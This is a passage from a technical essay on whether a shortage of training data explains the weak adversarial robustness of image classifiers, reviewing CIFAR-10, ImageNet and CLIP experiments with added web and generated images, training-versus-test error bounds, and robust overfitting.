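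Uesato and colleagues used the same web collection and saw a much smaller improvement. The table gives their results for a 34-layer wide residual network under a 20-step attack of the kind common at the time and under MultiTargeted, a stronger attack that targets each wrong class in turn.

| Web images added | Clean accuracy | 20-step attack | MultiTargeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (published TRADES network) | 84.92% | 57.11% | 52.58% |
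| 100,000 | 86.04% | 59.41% | 52.64% |
| 200,000 | 85.85% | 62.18% | 53.35% |
| 500,000 | 78.34% | 58.04% | 48.99% |

With 200,000 web images, the gain was 5.07 points under the weaker attack but only 0.77 under the stronger one. Gains from additional data can therefore look larger than they are if the test is weak, and this may apply to the 62.5% of Carmon and colleagues, which comes from a PGD attack. (The two groups' networks scored within about a point of each other under the 20-step attack.)

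With 500,000 web images, accuracy fell on every measure, and Uesato and colleagues attributed the drop to images that did not belong to the CIFAR-10 classes. They had chosen images by search keyword and then by the confidence of an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, which assigns every image to one of its classes even if it belongs to none. Carmon and colleagues used a selection method that could reject such images, and their 500,000 images helped. The groups also used different loss functions and batch sizes, so the selection method probably explains the different results, but this is not proven.

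### Images from a generator

The owners of 80 Million Tiny Images later withdrew it because it contained offensive pictures. In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) tried to replace it with images from generative models trained only on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. They labelled the generated images with an ordinary classifier that had 95.68% clean accuracy, trained a WRN-28-10 with TRADES on a mixture of real and generated images, and tested it with AutoAttack combined with MultiTargeted.

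Their crudest generator was a single multivariate Gaussian for each class, fitted to the class's 5,000 training images. They drew 100,000 samples per class, which look like blurry smudges of colour. Robust accuracy rose by 0.93 points when these samples made up a fifth of each training batch. The baseline varied by 0.39 points over ten runs, so the effect is small but probably real.

Four neural generators produced a million images each, and the gains were very different:

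| Source of one million additional images | FID | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 54.44% |
| Gaussian fit for each class | 117.62 | 55.37% |
| VDVAE, a variational autoencoder | 26.44 | 55.51% |
| BigGAN, an adversarial generator | 13.78 | 55.99% |
| StyleGAN2, an adversarial generator | 2.57 | 58.17% |
| DDPM, a diffusion model | 3.15 | 60.73% |

Every row below the baseline uses the same number of images and the same network, yet the gain ranges from 0.93 to 6.29 points. A better FID goes with a larger gain except at the bottom of the table, where StyleGAN2 has a better FID than the diffusion model but gives a less robust network. Gowal and colleagues suggest that StyleGAN2 had slightly memorised its training images, so its samples added less new information. They found that a StyleGAN2 sample was somewhat less likely than a diffusion sample to have an unseen test image as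 its nearest neighbour.

Then they increased the number of diffusion images from one million to 100 million and trained for 2,000 epochs instead of 400. (An epoch here is 50,000 images, whatever the size of the pool.) Robust accuracy rose from 60.73% to 63.38%. On a larger network, WRN-70-16, with 267 million parameters, it rose from 63.58% to 66.10%. Both gains average about 1.3 points for each tenfold increase in images, even with five times as much training.

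These experiments support a weaker version of the data-scarcity explanation than the theorem does. The theorem concerns the number of independent examples from the true source, and a generator trained on 50,000 photographs supplies none. In the two-cloud problem, drawing new examples from a Gaussian fitted to the original ones would not help an optimal learner, because the fit contains no information that the original examples lack. If generated images help on CIFAR-10, then either the generator's built-in assumptions suit photographs, or adversarial training had not extracted all the information in the 50,000 photographs. Both explanations are compatible with a shortage of training images, but neither implies that the photographs are too few to determine a more robust classifier.

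### From 50,000 to 50 million

Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) ran the most detailed of these size experiments in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*. They sampled images from a newer diffusion model, EDM, with an FID of about 1.8. EDM generates images for a requested class, so each image comes with its label. They trained the same WRN-28-10 for 400 epochs on the 50,000 real images plus a varying number of generated ones.

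| Generated images | Best epoch | Clean accuracy, best | PGD with 40 steps, best | AutoAttack, best epoch | AutoAttack, last epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91 | 84.55% | 55.66% | 54.37% | 45.29% |
| 50,000 | 171 | 86.15% | 56.96% | 55.71% | 48.85% |
| 100,000 | 274 | 88.20% | 59.85% | 58.85% | 53.42% |
| 200,000 | 365 | 89.71% | 61.69% | 59.91% | 59.11% |
| 500,000 | 395 | 90.76% | 63.85% | 62.76% | 62.77% |
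| 1 million | 394 | 91.13% | 64.67% | 63.35% | 63.50% |
| 5 million | 395 | 91.15% | 64.88% | 64.05% | 64.05% |
| 10 million | 396 | 91.25% | 65.03% | 64.19% | 64.28% |
| 20 million | 399 | 91.17% | 65.21% | 64.27% | 64.16% |
| 50 million | 395 | 91.24% | 65.35% | 64.53% | 64.51% |

The best epoch is the one with the highest PGD accuracy on separate validation images. Without generated images it comes early, at epoch 91, and robust accuracy then falls by nine points before training ends. Stopping at epoch 91 avoids that loss without adding images. The best-epoch gain of 10.2 points is therefore a fairer measure of the effect of more data than the last-epoch gain of 19.2 points.

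The sizes in the table include five pairs that are exactly ten times apart:

| Increase in generated images | Gain, AutoAttack at best epoch | Gain, PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 to 500,000 | 7.05 points | 6.89 points |
| 100,000 to 1 million | 4.50 points | 4.82 points |
| 500,000 to 5 million | 1.29 points | 1.03 points |
| 1 million to 10 million | 0.84 points | 0.36 points |
| 5 million to 50 million | 0.48 points | 0.47 points |

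If the real images are also counted, the increases in the top two rows are only 5.5-fold and sevenfold, and the gains per tenfold increase become 9.5 and 5.3 points. A tenfold increase therefore adds several points below a million images and less than one point above a million.

The final increase, from 20 to 50 million images, adds 0.26 points under AutoAttack at the best epoch, 0.35 at the last epoch and 0.14 under PGD. Wang and colleagues trained the one-million-image network five times, and its AutoAttack score varied by 0.12 points. If the larger runs vary as much, a difference of 0.26 between two single runs could easily be chance, although the gain of 0.48 from 5 to 50 million probably isn't.

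Adding 500,000 generated images to 50,000 real ones raises PGD accuracy by 8.2 points, or 7.9 points per tenfold increase in training images. Carmon and colleagues got 8.1 points per tenfold increase by adding the same number of web photographs, with the same architecture. The two experiments differ in training length and other settings, so the close match is partly luck. Still, it suggests that 500,000 good generated images raise PGD accuracy roughly as much as 500,000 imperfectly chosen photographs.

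The network is the same size in every row, so this comes close to testing the sample-size account against its rivals. Below a million images, the curve contradicts any account on which more images cannot help a network of fixed size. It is compatible with accounts on which a network of a given size has a minimum robust error. The 10.2-point gain closed 28% of the gap between a network trained on real images alone and the human ceiling of 90.46%, or 22% of the gap between that network and 100%.

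### Why the curve flattens

A curve like this can flatten because the network is too small to use more data, because the added images are too different from the test images, or because more data would not help even without those limits. It can also flatten because training is too short to use all the images, so training length has to be ruled out before the other causes.

Each run in the size experiment trained for 400 epochs of 50,000 images, or 20 million images in total. Wang and colleagues give the generated share as 70% in one place and 80%, for large pools, in another, so 14 to 16 million of these were generated. The runs with pools of 20 and 50 million generated images therefore each used at most 16 million different ones, and comparing them cannot measure the value of the larger pool's extra 30 million.

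Longer training helped only when the network had enough images to train on. With a pool of 20 million images and larger batches, AutoAttack accuracy was 63.69% after 400 epochs, 65.66% after 800, 67.14% after 1,600 and 67.31% after 2,400. Without generated images, increasing training from 400 to 800 epochs lowered the best score from 54.57% to 53.13%.

Short training also understates the benefit of more data. At 400 epochs, training on 20 million images instead of one million improved the result by 0.9 points. At 800 epochs the improvement was 1.7 points, although the batch size also differed, which made a difference of about 0.2 points in a separate test.

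One comparison between Wang and colleagues' runs avoids most of this problem. They trained the WRN-28-10 for 1,600 epochs with a batch size of 2,048, once on 20 million generated images and once on 50 million. A run of that length draws 64 million generated images, more than either pool contains. The score was 67.14% with 20 million images and 67.17% with 50 million, so for this network and generator, using 2.5 times as many images made no measurable improvement.

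#### A network that is too small

Wang and colleagues attributed the flattening to the network's limited capacity and used the larger WRN-70-16 for their best result. Trained on 50 million images for 2,000 epochs, it reached 70.69%, which was a record at the time and is about three points below the current one.

But larger networks are also more robust without additional images. In the baselines of Gowal and colleagues, trained without generated data, the small ResNet-18 scored 50.64%, the WRN-28-10 54.44% and the WRN-70-16 57.14%. To tell whether a network is too small to make full use of extra images, an experiment therefore has to compare how much small and large networks gain from the same increase, not just their scores.

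The evidence is mixed on whether larger networks gain more from extra images. When Wang and colleagues went from one million images and short training to 50 million and long training, the WRN-28-10 gained 3.8 points and the larger WRN-70-16 gained 5.2. In a comparable experiment, Gowal and colleagues increased the number of images a hundredfold, and the WRN-28-10 gained 2.65 points and the WRN-70-16 gained 2.52. The ResNet-18 improved by 7.9 points between no generated images and 100 million, almost as much as the two larger networks, which improved by nine.

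Results on ImageNet also hint that capacity matters. When Gowal and colleagues added five million generated images to adversarial training on ImageNet, a ResNet-152 improved from 44.44% to 45.30%, but the smaller ResNet-50 improved only from 42.57% to 42.75%. Uesato and colleagues found that after they added web data, robust accuracy was low even on the training images. With 200,000 web images, increasing the depth of their network from 34 to 106 layers raised accuracy under the stronger attack from 53.35% to 56.30%.

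Network size therefore explains some of the flattening, and probably more when the images are good. But it does not explain why Gowal and colleagues' hundredfold increase in images helped a network with 267 million parameters so little.

#### Images unlike the test set

The cleanest measurement of this effect holds the number of images constant. Starting from 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images, Uesato and colleagues added 32,000 unlabelled ones, either from CIFAR-10 itself or from the web collection. The network reached 54.1% with the CIFAR-10 images and 48.6% with the web images, a difference of 5.5 points. Adding the web images was still far better than adding none.

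Carmon and colleagues varied the mixture more gradually by replacing part of their 500,000 selected images with random ones from the collection. Robust accuracy fell as the share of random images grew, and using only random images gave a negligible gain over the baseline. With 80% selected images, robust accuracy was close to that of the full selection, so a modest amount of irrelevant data does little harm.

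With generated images, one can estimate the mismatch by testing on new samples from the same generator. Gowal and colleagues trained a WRN-28-10 only on generated images and compared its robust accuracy on held-out samples with its accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set. The gap was 5.74 points with a million diffusion images. With BigGAN images it was 51.61 points, because the network classified BigGAN's output very well but photographs poorly. These gaps correspond only approximately to the mismatch term M, since generated images may be easier to classify than real ones.

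A better generator can reduce that term. Wang and colleagues reached 63.35% with one million EDM images and 400 epochs, about the same score as a 2021 network of the same size trained on 100 million DDPM images for 2,000 epochs. Better image quality seems to have made up for most of the hundredfold difference in quantity, but changes to the labels also helped. Using EDM's built-in labels instead of labels guessed by a classifier added about 0.9 points, and label smoothing, which softens the training labels, added about 0.5.

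Image quality also changes partway through the size table. For the one-million row, Wang and colleagues generated five million images and kept the 20% in each class that an ordinary classifier scored highest. For larger pools, they kept every image. The step from one to five million therefore adds images but also removes the selection, so if the selection helped, the table understates the benefit of quantity alone at that step.

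#### A real limit

If more data could no longer help, accuracy would stay flat as images were added, even with a larger network, longer training and images from the true source. None of these experiments meets all three conditions. Accuracy was flat between 20 and 50 million images, but that comparison meets only the condition on training length, and the larger network later scored 3.5 points higher on the same 50 million images. The smaller network's plateau is therefore not a limit of the task.

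The generator itself may limit robustness. EDM learned CIFAR-10 from the same 50,000 photographs as the classifier, and adding more of its samples would only represent EDM's version of CIFAR-10 more precisely, including its mistakes. A plateau in robustness as generated images are added therefore can't be used to estimate the effect of 50 million new photographs.

Photographs that resemble those in CIFAR-10 are hard to find. Carmon and colleagues had more than 65 million candidates left after removing near-copies of the test images, but judged that not many more than 500,000 of them were relevant to the ten classes. Web images added beyond that number would have been less and less like CIFAR-10, so any curve through the results would again have mixed the effects of quantity and quality.

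## Training error compared with test error

A network that no longer gains from extra images may be failing on the images it already has. Suppose an adversarially trained network misclassifies 30% of its training images under attack. Training repeatedly paired those images with their correct labels, so a lack of images cannot explain these errors. If the network misclassifies 35% of test images under attack, a data shortage can explain at most the remaining five percentage points.

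This is a serious objection to the data-scarcity explanation. A short argument makes it precise by bounding the best error a network could reach between its training error and its test error.

### The sandwich argument

Consider a fixed model class, the set of all classifiers that one network architecture can become with different weights. For a classifier f in this class, let R(f) be its robust error on the distribution the images come from, and R̂ₙ(f) its robust error on n random training images from that distribution. Ideal training on n images would find f̂ₙ, the classifier in the class with the lowest R̂ₙ. With unlimited images, it would find f*, the one with the lowest R.

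1. On the training images, f̂ₙ does at least as well as f*, because it has the lowest training error in the class.
2. The choice of f* does not depend on which images ended up in the training set, so those images are a fair test of it. Averaged over all possible training sets, the training error of f* equals R(f*).
3. On the source as a whole, no classifier in the class beats f*, so R(f*) is at most R(f̂ₙ).

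Together these give

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat R_n(\hat f_n)\big]\ \le\ R(f^*)\ \le\ \mathbb{E}\big[R(\hat f_n)\big]$$

The expected training error is at most R(f*), the best error the class can reach, and R(f*) is at most the expected test error. More images can bring the test error down towards R(f*) but not below it, so they can remove at most the robust generalization gap. These bounds hold on average, but that matters little in practice, since with 50,000 images chance moves the training error of a fixed classifier by only about 0.2 percentage points.

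The same reasoning shows that the expected training error cannot fall as the dataset grows. Leaving out each of n + 1 images in turn gives n + 1 smaller sets. The best classifier for each smaller set does at least as well on that set as the classifier that best fits all n + 1 images. Averaging over the smaller sets gives the result. A larger dataset therefore gives a lower limit on R(f*) that is at least as high.

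The bound is loose when a network can memorise its training set. If every CIFAR-10 image had a random label, a large enough network could memorise the 50,000 training images and reach zero robust training error, but it would misclassify 90% of new images. The gap would be 90 points, yet more training images would not lower the test error, because random labels cannot be predicted. A low training error therefore does not show that more data would help, although a high one does limit how much it could.

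### What breaks the bound

The argument assumes that training finds the classifier with the lowest training error. An untrained ten-class network misclassifies about 90% of both training and test images, so its gap is about zero, even though it could learn a lot from data. Early stopping is a milder case. It ends training before the training error has finished falling, so the training error can lie above R(f*), and the gap then understates how much additional images could help.

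Penalties on large weights can also shrink the gap between training and test error. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, trained CIFAR-10 networks with penalties of different strengths. The strongest penalties closed the gap completely, but those networks ended with worse robust test error, so a small gap can mean that a network has learned little.

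Training programs also minimise a loss rather than the error rate. The three steps hold equally for the average loss under attack, but the network with the lowest loss does not necessarily make the fewest mistakes.

Data augmentation breaks the assumption that training and test images come from the same source. Random crops and flips change images only mildly, but mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels, can make training images harder than test images. Generated images also come from a different source. The bounds then apply to the best error on the training mixture, which may differ from the best error on CIFAR-10 photographs.

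The argument can also fail because attacks are inexact. If the same PGD attack measures both training and test error, the argument still works for error under that attack, although the true robust error is higher. It fails when a network is trained against a weak attack and tested against a strong one. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) trained an Inception v3 network on ImageNet with single-step gradient attacks. At a budget of 8/255, it classified 74.5% of test images correctly against a single-step attack but only 3.0% against a multi-step version.

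In another experiment by Kurakin and colleagues, the single-step attack used the true label to compute the perturbation. The network scored 88.7% on attacked images and 76.6% on unaltered ones, although an exact attack cannot raise accuracy. They concluded that the network had learned to recognise the label from the pattern of the perturbation. A low training error under such an attack gives almost no information about R(f*).

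### Robust overfitting

Under attack, the 2018 CIFAR-10 network of Schmidt and colleagues had almost no training error but 53% test error, so the best robust error its model class can achieve could be anywhere from about zero to 53%. The network also misclassified about 13% of unaltered test images, so the attack added about 40 percentage points. On MNIST, training and test error were almost equal, so more training images could hardly have helped if training came close to the minimum possible error.

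Part of the CIFAR-10 gap came from training for too long. Rice and colleagues repeated the experiment with a WRN-28-10 and measured its error throughout 200 epochs of training. The learning rate, which sets the size of each weight adjustment, dropped tenfold at epochs 100 and 150. Robust test error reached its minimum of 43.2% shortly after the first drop, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, while robust training loss kept falling. When they varied the network's width, the checkpoint with the lowest robust test error always had a higher robust training error than the network at the end of training.

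They named this pattern robust overfitting and found it on four datasets. The table compares each network at its most robust checkpoint with its average over the last five epochs.

| Dataset and budget | Robust test error, best | Robust test error, end | Clean test error, best | Clean test error, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% | 10.2% | 10.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% | 13.9% | 13.4% |
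| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% | 47.3% | 45.9% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% | 37.0% | 50.5% |

On the three smaller datasets, clean error fell slightly while robust error rose by 6.6 to 8.2 points, so clean accuracy alone would have given no reason to stop training.

Choosing the best checkpoints on the test set could make their test error look too low. To check this, Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images while training a smaller ResNet-18, and stopped when robust error on those images was lowest. Robust test error was 46.9%, compared with 46.7% for the checkpoint chosen on the test set, so the selection method made almost no difference.

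Early stopping also accounted for some apparent progress in training methods. The published robust error of 43.4% for TRADES came from a checkpoint saved soon after the first drop in the learning rate. The best checkpoint from ordinary adversarial training with the same architecture had a robust error of 42.3% against the same 20-step attack.

The 2021 survey *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness* describes the gap between training and test accuracy as severe overfitting and traces this observation to Schmidt and colleagues. But a gap can exist without robust overfitting, the late rise in test error. Stopping early prevents that rise but still leaves a large test error of 43.2%.

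In the sandwich argument, the best checkpoint gives an upper limit on R(f*), because R(f*) cannot exceed the true robust error of any network in the class, however that network was obtained. The 50,000 CIFAR-10 images were therefore enough to lower this limit for a WRN-28-10 from 51.4% to 43.2%, ignoring errors that a stronger attack would find. The network that Wang and colleagues trained on 20 million generated images lowers it to 32.7% under AutoAttack, although it uses a different activation function, so the two classes are not quite identical. The lower limit stays near zero because networks of this size can memorise the original training set.

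Rice and colleagues tried the usual remedies for overfitting on the ResNet-18, including weight penalties, mixup and cutout, which blanks out a random patch of each image. None did better than early stopping. At the end of training, robust test error was 48.8% with cutout and 49.1% with mixup.

Adding 500,000 web images was the exception. The best checkpoint then had a robust error of 40.2%, 6.5 points below the best without them. This probably overstates the gain, because test error still varied by almost ten points between epochs after training error had settled, and 40.2% was the lowest value. The average over the last five epochs was 47.1%, about the same as early stopping without the extra images. Still, the steady late rise in test error largely disappeared, as one would expect if too few images had caused it.

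### Training error as the dataset grows

As Wang and colleagues enlarged the pool of generated images, robust training accuracy fell and robust test accuracy rose, narrowing the gap between them.

The reported gap between training and test accuracy without generated images is nearly 60 points in the last epoch. That seems too high, since test accuracy under PGD was 46.47%, and even perfect training accuracy would give a gap of only 53.53 points. The training loss was near zero, so the true gap was probably close to that limit.

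Robust overfitting shrank as each generated image appeared less often in training. A 400-epoch run used about 14 million generated images, counting repeats, so each image in a pool of 100,000 appeared about 140 times. With that pool, robust accuracy under AutoAttack fell by 5.4 points after the best epoch. It fell by 0.8 points with a pool of 200,000, where each image appeared about 70 times, and did not fall with a pool of 500,000, where each appeared about 28 times.

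Repetition alone does not explain the pattern. In all three runs, each of the 50,000 real photographs appeared about 120 times, but this did not cause overfitting when the training data included enough generated images. The generated images may have prevented the network from fitting peculiarities of the photographs, or the photographs may have made up too small a share of each batch to cause much overfitting.

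Wang and colleagues found that the gap between training and test error stopped closing at about 500,000 generated images. With 50 million, test accuracy under PGD was 65.23% in the last epoch, so the remaining gap was 34.77 points minus the percentage of training examples the network still misclassified.

Even this remaining gap could not be removed by more samples from the same generator. A run of 400 epochs uses only part of the largest pool, so it need not repeat any generated image. The network's error on the generated images it trains on is then practically the same as its error on unseen ones. The gap between training and test accuracy must therefore come from the repeated photographs and from differences between generated and real images. To narrow it, researchers would need a better generator or new photographs.

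At this size, the network's errors on generated images are a sign that it cannot fit them or has not trained long enough. Wang and colleagues suggest that some of the generated images are hard to classify robustly. Longer training also improved test accuracy, so the training error after 400 epochs was probably well above the minimum for this architecture.

### Evidence from ImageNet

ImageNet's much larger training set is harder to fit than CIFAR-10's, even without an attack. Kurakin and colleagues noted that the best ImageNet models of the time typically had a high training error. They used this to explain why adversarial training lowered clean accuracy on ImageNet from 78.4% to 77.6%, although earlier studies on small datasets had found that it raised clean accuracy. Adversarial training limits overfitting on a small dataset, but on ImageNet it may increase training error by more than it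 narrows the gap between training and test error.

This is only indirect evidence about robust training error, because the explanation concerns accuracy on unaltered images. But their experiments with network size support the same conclusion. They varied the number of filters in Inception v3 from half to twice the usual number, and the adversarially trained networks became steadily more robust to single-step attacks as their size increased. Training against multi-step attacks gave no benefit, and they thought much larger models might be needed for it to help.

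Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, tested this with much deeper networks, trained only on images attacked with 30 steps of PGD. Going from 152 to 338 layers raised their robust accuracy by 2.4 points. It raised the clean accuracy of ordinarily trained networks by only 0.5 points, and those gains had nearly stopped by 200 layers. Robust accuracy was still rising at 638 layers. The deepest adversarially trained network also had 68.7% clean accuracy, 6.1 points more than the 152-layer one.

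Their robust accuracies are not comparable with those on the leaderboard. The perturbation budget was 16/255, four times the usual one for ImageNet, but the attack targeted one randomly chosen class per image. Such an attack is easier to resist than one that succeeds by causing any misclassification.

Xie and Yuille interpret the gains from depth as a sign that a 152-layer network underfits adversarial images. That is plausible, but larger networks can also do better for other reasons. When Rice and colleagues doubled the width of their CIFAR-10 network, robust test error fell from 43.2% to 41.8% at the best checkpoint and from 51.4% to 48.8% at the end of training. Both networks overfitted, so a larger network can generalise better even when training error is not the main problem. The ImageNet gains from depth would be stronger evidence of underfitting if training error had fallen by a similar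 amount.

The training procedure may also be partly responsible for a high training error on ImageNet. Xie and Yuille improved the 152-layer network by 3.0 points, without adding layers or images, by making its normalisation layers use the same fixed statistics in the last ten training epochs as in testing. The original training had evidently not found the best classifier that this architecture allows.

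The ImageNet result of Rice and colleagues is weak evidence that the network had memorised 1.28 million images. Robust test error rose by 22.8 points when they continued training a published ResNet-50, which seems to contradict underfitting. But the error varied widely, with a standard deviation of 8.9 points over the last five epochs, and clean error also rose by 13.5 points, which did not happen on the other datasets. Unstable training may therefore account for some of the rise.

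### Does training error refute a data shortage?

Defenders of the data-scarcity explanation can reply that the sandwich argument applies only to a fixed model class. A larger network can represent everything a smaller one can, so its best achievable error and its minimum error on a given training set are no higher. Enlarging the network can therefore replace training error with a generalization gap, which more images can then reduce. If data and model size have to grow together, as the law of robustness also suggests, nonzero training error shows that model size is also a constraint but doesn't rule out a shortage of data.

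Results for CIFAR-10 allow a rough check of this reply. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, adding 50 million generated images raised the robust accuracy of the smaller WRN-28-10 by 12.8 points under AutoAttack. The larger WRN-70-16 gained 13.6 points, measured from the baseline of Gowal and co-authors. Using more data and a larger network together thus gives only about 0.8 points more than the sum of the separate gains. That difference could easily be an artefact, because training length and other settings differ between the runs with and without generated images. Still, more data and a larger network each seem to help without the other.

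On CIFAR-100, the benefit of more images also depends somewhat on network size. Increasing the number of generated images from one million to 50 million and training for longer raised robust accuracy by 3.2 points for the smaller network and 4.0 points for the larger one.

With 50,000 photographs, adding images helps far more than adding parameters. Once the smaller network has 50 million generated images, the next tenfold increase would probably add less than half a point, while using about seven times as many parameters adds 3.5 points. At that stage, the network's remaining errors are mostly not due to a lack of images like these.

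Proponents of the data-scarcity explanation can attribute high robust training error to a network that is too small, then predict that a larger one will need more data. This makes the explanation harder to test. It would be weakened if robust training error stayed high however large the network became and however long it trained. Some of that error would not be evidence against it, though, because attacks on training images can also change what a person sees, which makes the original label wrong regardless of data or capacity.

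## Models trained on ImageNet and on web-scale data

Companies now train vision models on hundreds of millions or even billions of images, and attackers still fool them. Critics of the data-scarcity explanation take this as a refutation, but nearly all of these models learned from unaltered images, so their failures are evidence only about ordinary training. Very few models have been trained at that scale on images altered by attacks.

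### Large models without adversarial training

The best-studied large model is CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned web images. CLIP learns to match pictures to text, so it can classify a photograph by comparing it with a short phrase for each class. *Text-Guided Attention is All You Need for Zero-Shot Robustness in Vision-Language Models* (2024) reports that CLIP's robust accuracy under AutoAttack is 0.09% at a budget of 1/255, which is a quarter of the usual ImageNet budget and the smallest change an ordinary image file can store.

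Other tests give the same result when the attack is strong. *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness* (2024) reports that CLIP's accuracy across several datasets averages 17.38% under ten-step PGD, but only 1.74% under AutoAttack at the same budget of 1/255. In *Robust CLIP* (2024), two of AutoAttack's gradient attacks, with 100 steps each, reduced CLIP's accuracy to zero at 2/255 and 4/255.

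Networks trained on far fewer images do about as badly. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) compares eight networks trained on ImageNet, one with labels and seven with self-supervised methods, which don't use labels. Their clean accuracy was between 69% and 76%, and the strongest attacks reduced it to at most 0.2%. In *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024), CLIP was more vulnerable than standard ImageNet models. CLIP was trained on about 300 times as many images, but with captions instead of class labels, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the number of images. Still, if the extra images made CLIP much more robust, the comparison would probably show it.

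DINOv2, a self-supervised model that Meta trained on 142 million carefully selected images, copes well with ordinary damage to an image but not with adversarial attacks. *Beyond Classification* (2025) found its smallest version remarkably resistant to blur, JPEG compression, mirroring and the removal of colour, but a plain PGD attack ruined its performance on every measure. *Robustness Tokens* (2025) covers all four sizes, from 23 million to 1.1 billion parameters, and calls the model "extremely vulnerable". The paper's attack needed no classification task. It made small pixel changes that pushed the model's internal description of an image as far as possible from the original one.

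These tests may be too harsh to show some progress. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) uses weaker attacks because AutoAttack reduces nearly all models without adversarial training to below 10% accuracy. If a thousand times more data doubled the perturbation needed to fool a typical network, from a fifth of one brightness level to two fifths, every score at 4/255 would still be about zero. The CLIP result at 1/255 limits the size of any such hidden gain, which must lie almost entirely below one brightness level.

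CLIP lacked training on attacked images, and a relatively small number of them made a difference. *Robust CLIP* fine-tuned the model on attacked versions of the roughly 1.28 million ImageNet pictures, then tested attacks meant to force chosen outputs from LLaVA, a chatbot that uses CLIP to process images. The attacks worked easily with the original CLIP and failed completely with the versions fine-tuned at 4/255. The 400 million unaltered images CLIP was originally trained on presumably helped the fine-tuning, but on their own they had provided almost no resistance.

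The objection therefore succeeds against the claim about ordinary training. There is no sign that robustness rises as the amount of ordinary data grows from about a million to several hundred million images, and there was none when Carmon and colleagues trained an ordinary network on eleven times the usual number of CIFAR-10 images. No finite experiment can rule out that the necessary number of images is larger still, but anyone who argues this needs some evidence of such a rise.

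### Thirty-six models under larger changes

One study does report a benefit from scale. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, compared 36 models trained on anything from 1.2 million to 22 billion images, including versions of CLIP and DINOv2. They measured the attack success rate, the share of correctly classified images that a model gets wrong after the attack. The fitted relation to the number of training images N was

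$$\mathrm{ASR} = 55.53 - 3.16\,\log_{10} N$$

with ASR in per cent. A tenfold increase in data thus goes with a drop of about 3.2 points. From the smallest dataset to the largest, the fitted rate falls from 36% to 23%.

Larger datasets usually go with larger models, however, and in this sample the correlation between the two was 0.59. When Zimmerli and colleagues included the number of parameters P, they got

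$$\mathrm{ASR} = 137.67 - 0.46\,\log_{10} N - 12.53\,\log_{10} P$$

The benefit of a tenfold increase in data shrinks to 0.46 points, compared with 12.5 points for a tenfold increase in parameters. The two formulas are consistent if, in this sample, a tenfold larger dataset comes with a model about 1.6 times as large. The larger model would then account for 2.7 of the 3.2 points. Over the whole range of dataset sizes, more data alone would add about two points.

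The regression probably understates the effect of data relative to model size, because the parameter counts for the CLIP models seem to include the part that processes text. The study lists 149.6 million parameters for a CLIP model with the ViT-B/16 architecture (ViT stands for vision transformer), but 88.3 million for a ViT-B/16 trained with labels. CLIP models have some of the largest datasets, so overstating their parameter counts makes the regression attribute to model size an effect that may come from data. Among CLIP models with the same architecture, those trained on more images were almost always more robust. Data quality mattered as well. The largest DINOv2 model had the lowest attack success rate, 10.3%, and SigLIP models had slightly higher rates despite being trained on about 155 times as many images.

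These results don't carry over to adversarial examples in the usual sense, because the study's "attacks" didn't use the models' gradients and had no size limit. They included random shifts in hue or brightness, semi-transparent geometric overlays, added objects, blur, noise, and artistic renditions of the same class. DINOv2 did best in this study, but its accuracy collapses under PGD. Zimmerli and colleagues list gradient-based attacks as the next thing to test. Until the same models are tested that way, the slopes are evidence only about robustness to visible changes, for which more data and larger models do seem to help.

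### Whether ImageNet is a large dataset

Critics of the data-shortage explanation can cite the results of adversarial training on ImageNet. ImageNet is far larger than CIFAR-10, but the best robust accuracy on its leaderboard is lower, even though its perturbation budget is half as large.

However, total size is misleading because the datasets also differ in other ways that affect how much data a network needs. The last row of the table gives Bunzel's calculation of the average robust accuracy of the adversarially trained models on RobustBench.

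| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training images | 50,000 | 50,000 | 1.28 million |
| Classes | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Images per class | 5,000 | 500 | 1,280 |
| Values per image | 3,072 | 3,072 | 150,528 |
| Usual budget | 8/255 | 8/255 | 4/255 |
| Average robust accuracy | 53.44% | 32.12% | 46.69% |

An ImageNet classifier has to tell apart about half a million pairs of classes, compared with 45 for a ten-class dataset. At the usual resolution of 224 × 224 pixels, its images also have 49 times as many values for an attacker to change as 32 × 32 images.

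The ε²√d rule from Schmidt and colleagues' theorem gives a rough way to weigh these differences. Going from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet multiplies √d by seven, but halving the budget divides ε² by four, so the data requirement rises by a factor of 1.75. ImageNet has only 0.26 times as many images per class, so its ratio of required to available data would be almost seven times that of CIFAR-10.

That is probably the pessimistic end of the range. Neighbouring pixels in a high-resolution photograph are nearly identical, so the effective dimension grows much less than the pixel count. If it did not grow at all, the requirement would fall to a quarter, as the supply does, and ImageNet would have about as much data relative to its requirement as CIFAR-10. Either way, the calculation treats real classes as the theorem's two Gaussian clouds and assumes that classes are equally far apart in both datasets,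 which nobody has established. The calculation shows only that 1.28 million images could easily be too few.

CIFAR-100 allows a rough check, since it has the same number and size of images as CIFAR-10 but a tenth as many per class. Average robust accuracy is 21 points lower on CIFAR-100, and so is average clean accuracy (66.61% against 87.49%). The attack therefore lowers accuracy by about 34 points on both datasets, but it defeats 52% of the correct classifications on CIFAR-100 and 39% on CIFAR-10. I would not read much into either comparison, because the two leaderboards contain different models and having 100 classes makes the task harder in itself.

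So poor robustness on ImageNet is weak evidence against a data shortage. It is also weak evidence for one, because adversarially trained ImageNet networks seem to have trouble fitting even the images they already have. Training on more images would be a better test of whether data is the limit.

### Adversarial training on a billion web images

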